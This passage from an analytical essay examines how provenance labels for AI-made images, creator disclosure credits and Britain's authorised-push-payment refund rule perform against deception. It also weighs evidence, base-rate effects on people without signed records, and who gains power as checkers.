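*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) reports that platforms have used these signals poorly so far, citing an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The researchers uploaded AI-made content with standard provenance signals. Only 61 per cent of it received a label, and the platforms commonly stripped the signals out. Platforms had labelled 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts identified in sensitive subjects. Taking a screenshot also removes the provenance record. Viewers can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing record or label.

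Experts are more favorable to shifting trust to sources and checks than the record so far justifies. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 21 researchers, policymakers and other specialists, mostly European, in the second half of 2025. Respondents rated detection software about 3.4 out of 7 for effectiveness, the lowest of the five strategies in the survey, and preferred provenance standards and regulation. The sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, and respondents were comparing detection tools that have disappointed with a provenance system that few people have tried.

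LeeYouk and Karahalios built a more detailed alternative, in which creators credit AI much as a film credits its crew. Creators mark the parts of an image they changed with AI, say why they used AI, and can attach the original photograph. Viewers see each creator's history of disclosures and can blur the altered areas. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the viewers used this information to judge posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. But approving of a creator's openness didn't consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed.

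That distinction is sensible, but it is unclear whether people would keep making it in an ordinary feed. In an experiment that LeeYouk and Karahalios cite, labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. Participants treated information about the picture as information about the claim.

Creators also have reasons not to disclose their use of AI. One who had used AI only to fit magazine pictures to a layout worried that a label would lead people to assume AI had made the whole post. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. A system of credits will work only if honest disclosure hurts creators less than silence does. Offering detail on request might help, and Prajod and colleagues found that most readers who preferred a one-line notice about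 AI wanted to be able to ask for more.

### Making the banks pay

A government can also decide who pays when a check fails. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund eligible victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who took too little care. The rule mostly excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a person's own accounts.

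Charging the receiving bank was the main new feature. It gives that bank a reason to look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect stolen money and move it on. Customers don't see this kind of check and can't do it themselves.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that scam losses were about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The rule cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and claims handling. Refunds rose from 54 to 65 per cent of all losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that, over the first 18 months, firms refunded 88 per cent of the losses the rule covers.

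This seems to clash with the banks' figures, in which authorised fraud rose 19 per cent in 2025. Frontier Economics dates each scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams can take many months to realise they were scammed, so many claims closed in 2025 concern money that people sent before the rule existed.

The 21 per cent fall is less certain than it looks. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, before all the first year's victims had reported, and late reports could shrink the fall. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, which fits the idea that the rule gave them a reason to act, but firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year even without a new rule. Some fraud may also have moved to payments the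 rule doesn't cover.

The fall may also have been temporary. The banks' figures show another rise of 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, and old claims are a weaker explanation for this one. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began, according to the regulator's data.

Refunds could make customers careless, as Herley's reasoning about effort would predict. The regulator sees no sign of this, because firms rejected only 2 to 3 per cent of claims for lack of care. That is weak evidence, since the rejection rate also depends on how strict the firms are. A better reason to think customers haven't become careless is that only 24 per cent of them know the rule exists. If awareness grows, they could still become careless.

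### Time, strangers and gatekeepers

Under the break-even rule, calling back to confirm a large payment is easily worth the two minutes it takes. It is harder to justify the time news readers would need to look up sources, so newsrooms and platforms have to do most of that work. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had slowed some legitimate payments, though it saw little evidence of wider harm.

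The harm to honest strangers is more worrying, and it grows as more honest people adopt a system. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake and that no fake carries a valid signed record. The table shows how the share of fakes among pictures without a record rises with adoption.

| Genuine pictures with a record | Genuine pictures without one | Chance that a picture without a record is fake |
|---|---|---|
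| 10% | 8,910 | 1% |
| 90% | 990 | 9% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |

A missing record becomes a good reason to doubt a picture only once nearly all cameras sign their pictures. At that point, the 99 genuine pictures without a record are as suspect as the fakes. They would probably come from people with old phones, people who removed the record because it could identify them, and people in places the system never reached. A villager who films an airstrike could belong to all three groups. Dashti's proposal that judges treat a missing record as neutral makes sense today, but it will get harder to defend if more cameras sign their pictures.

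Call-backs have the same effect on a smaller scale. A company that pays only suppliers whose phone numbers it already has is safer, but a new supplier has to find someone at the company to vouch for it.

The people who run the checks also gain power. A platform can decide whose records it displays, and the makers of cameras and software decide who can sign. One firm can remove a check for everybody, as Planet Labs did in April 2026 when it stopped releasing the daily satellite images that investigators had used to verify events in the Middle East. Banks differ widely in how they treat victims. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of losses, though differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap.

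Governments would be awkward certifiers too. AP-NORC found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. If people treated a government seal on a video the same way, their belief in the video would depend partly on which party held the presidency.

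### Following people instead of asking them

To find out whether worry about fakes drives people to better sources, researchers would need to repeat the German experiment with a random sample of the public. An organisation with nothing to sell should run the quiz, since the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* may have earned some goodwill by offering it. With participants' consent, the researchers would record which sites and channels the participants used over the next year. If people without a newspaper subscription moved towards outlets with good records of accuracy, trust would be moving in the way the model predicts. It would not be moving that way if they only used their usual sources more or followed less news.

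Simulated scam calls could also test call-backs and code words, if a random half of the firms and families that agreed to take part practised them first. Some callers should pose as an impatient boss or a relative with a broken phone, and others should make genuine requests from unfamiliar numbers.

Some of the data needed to judge the British refund rule should already exist. Victims have 13 months to report a scam, so the deadline for scams in the rule's first year had passed by early November 2026. A full recount by the date of each scam, including payments outside the rule, would show whether fraud fell or only moved elsewhere. If the fall held up in that count, it would be the clearest case so far of a country reducing deception without its citizens getting better at recognising it.
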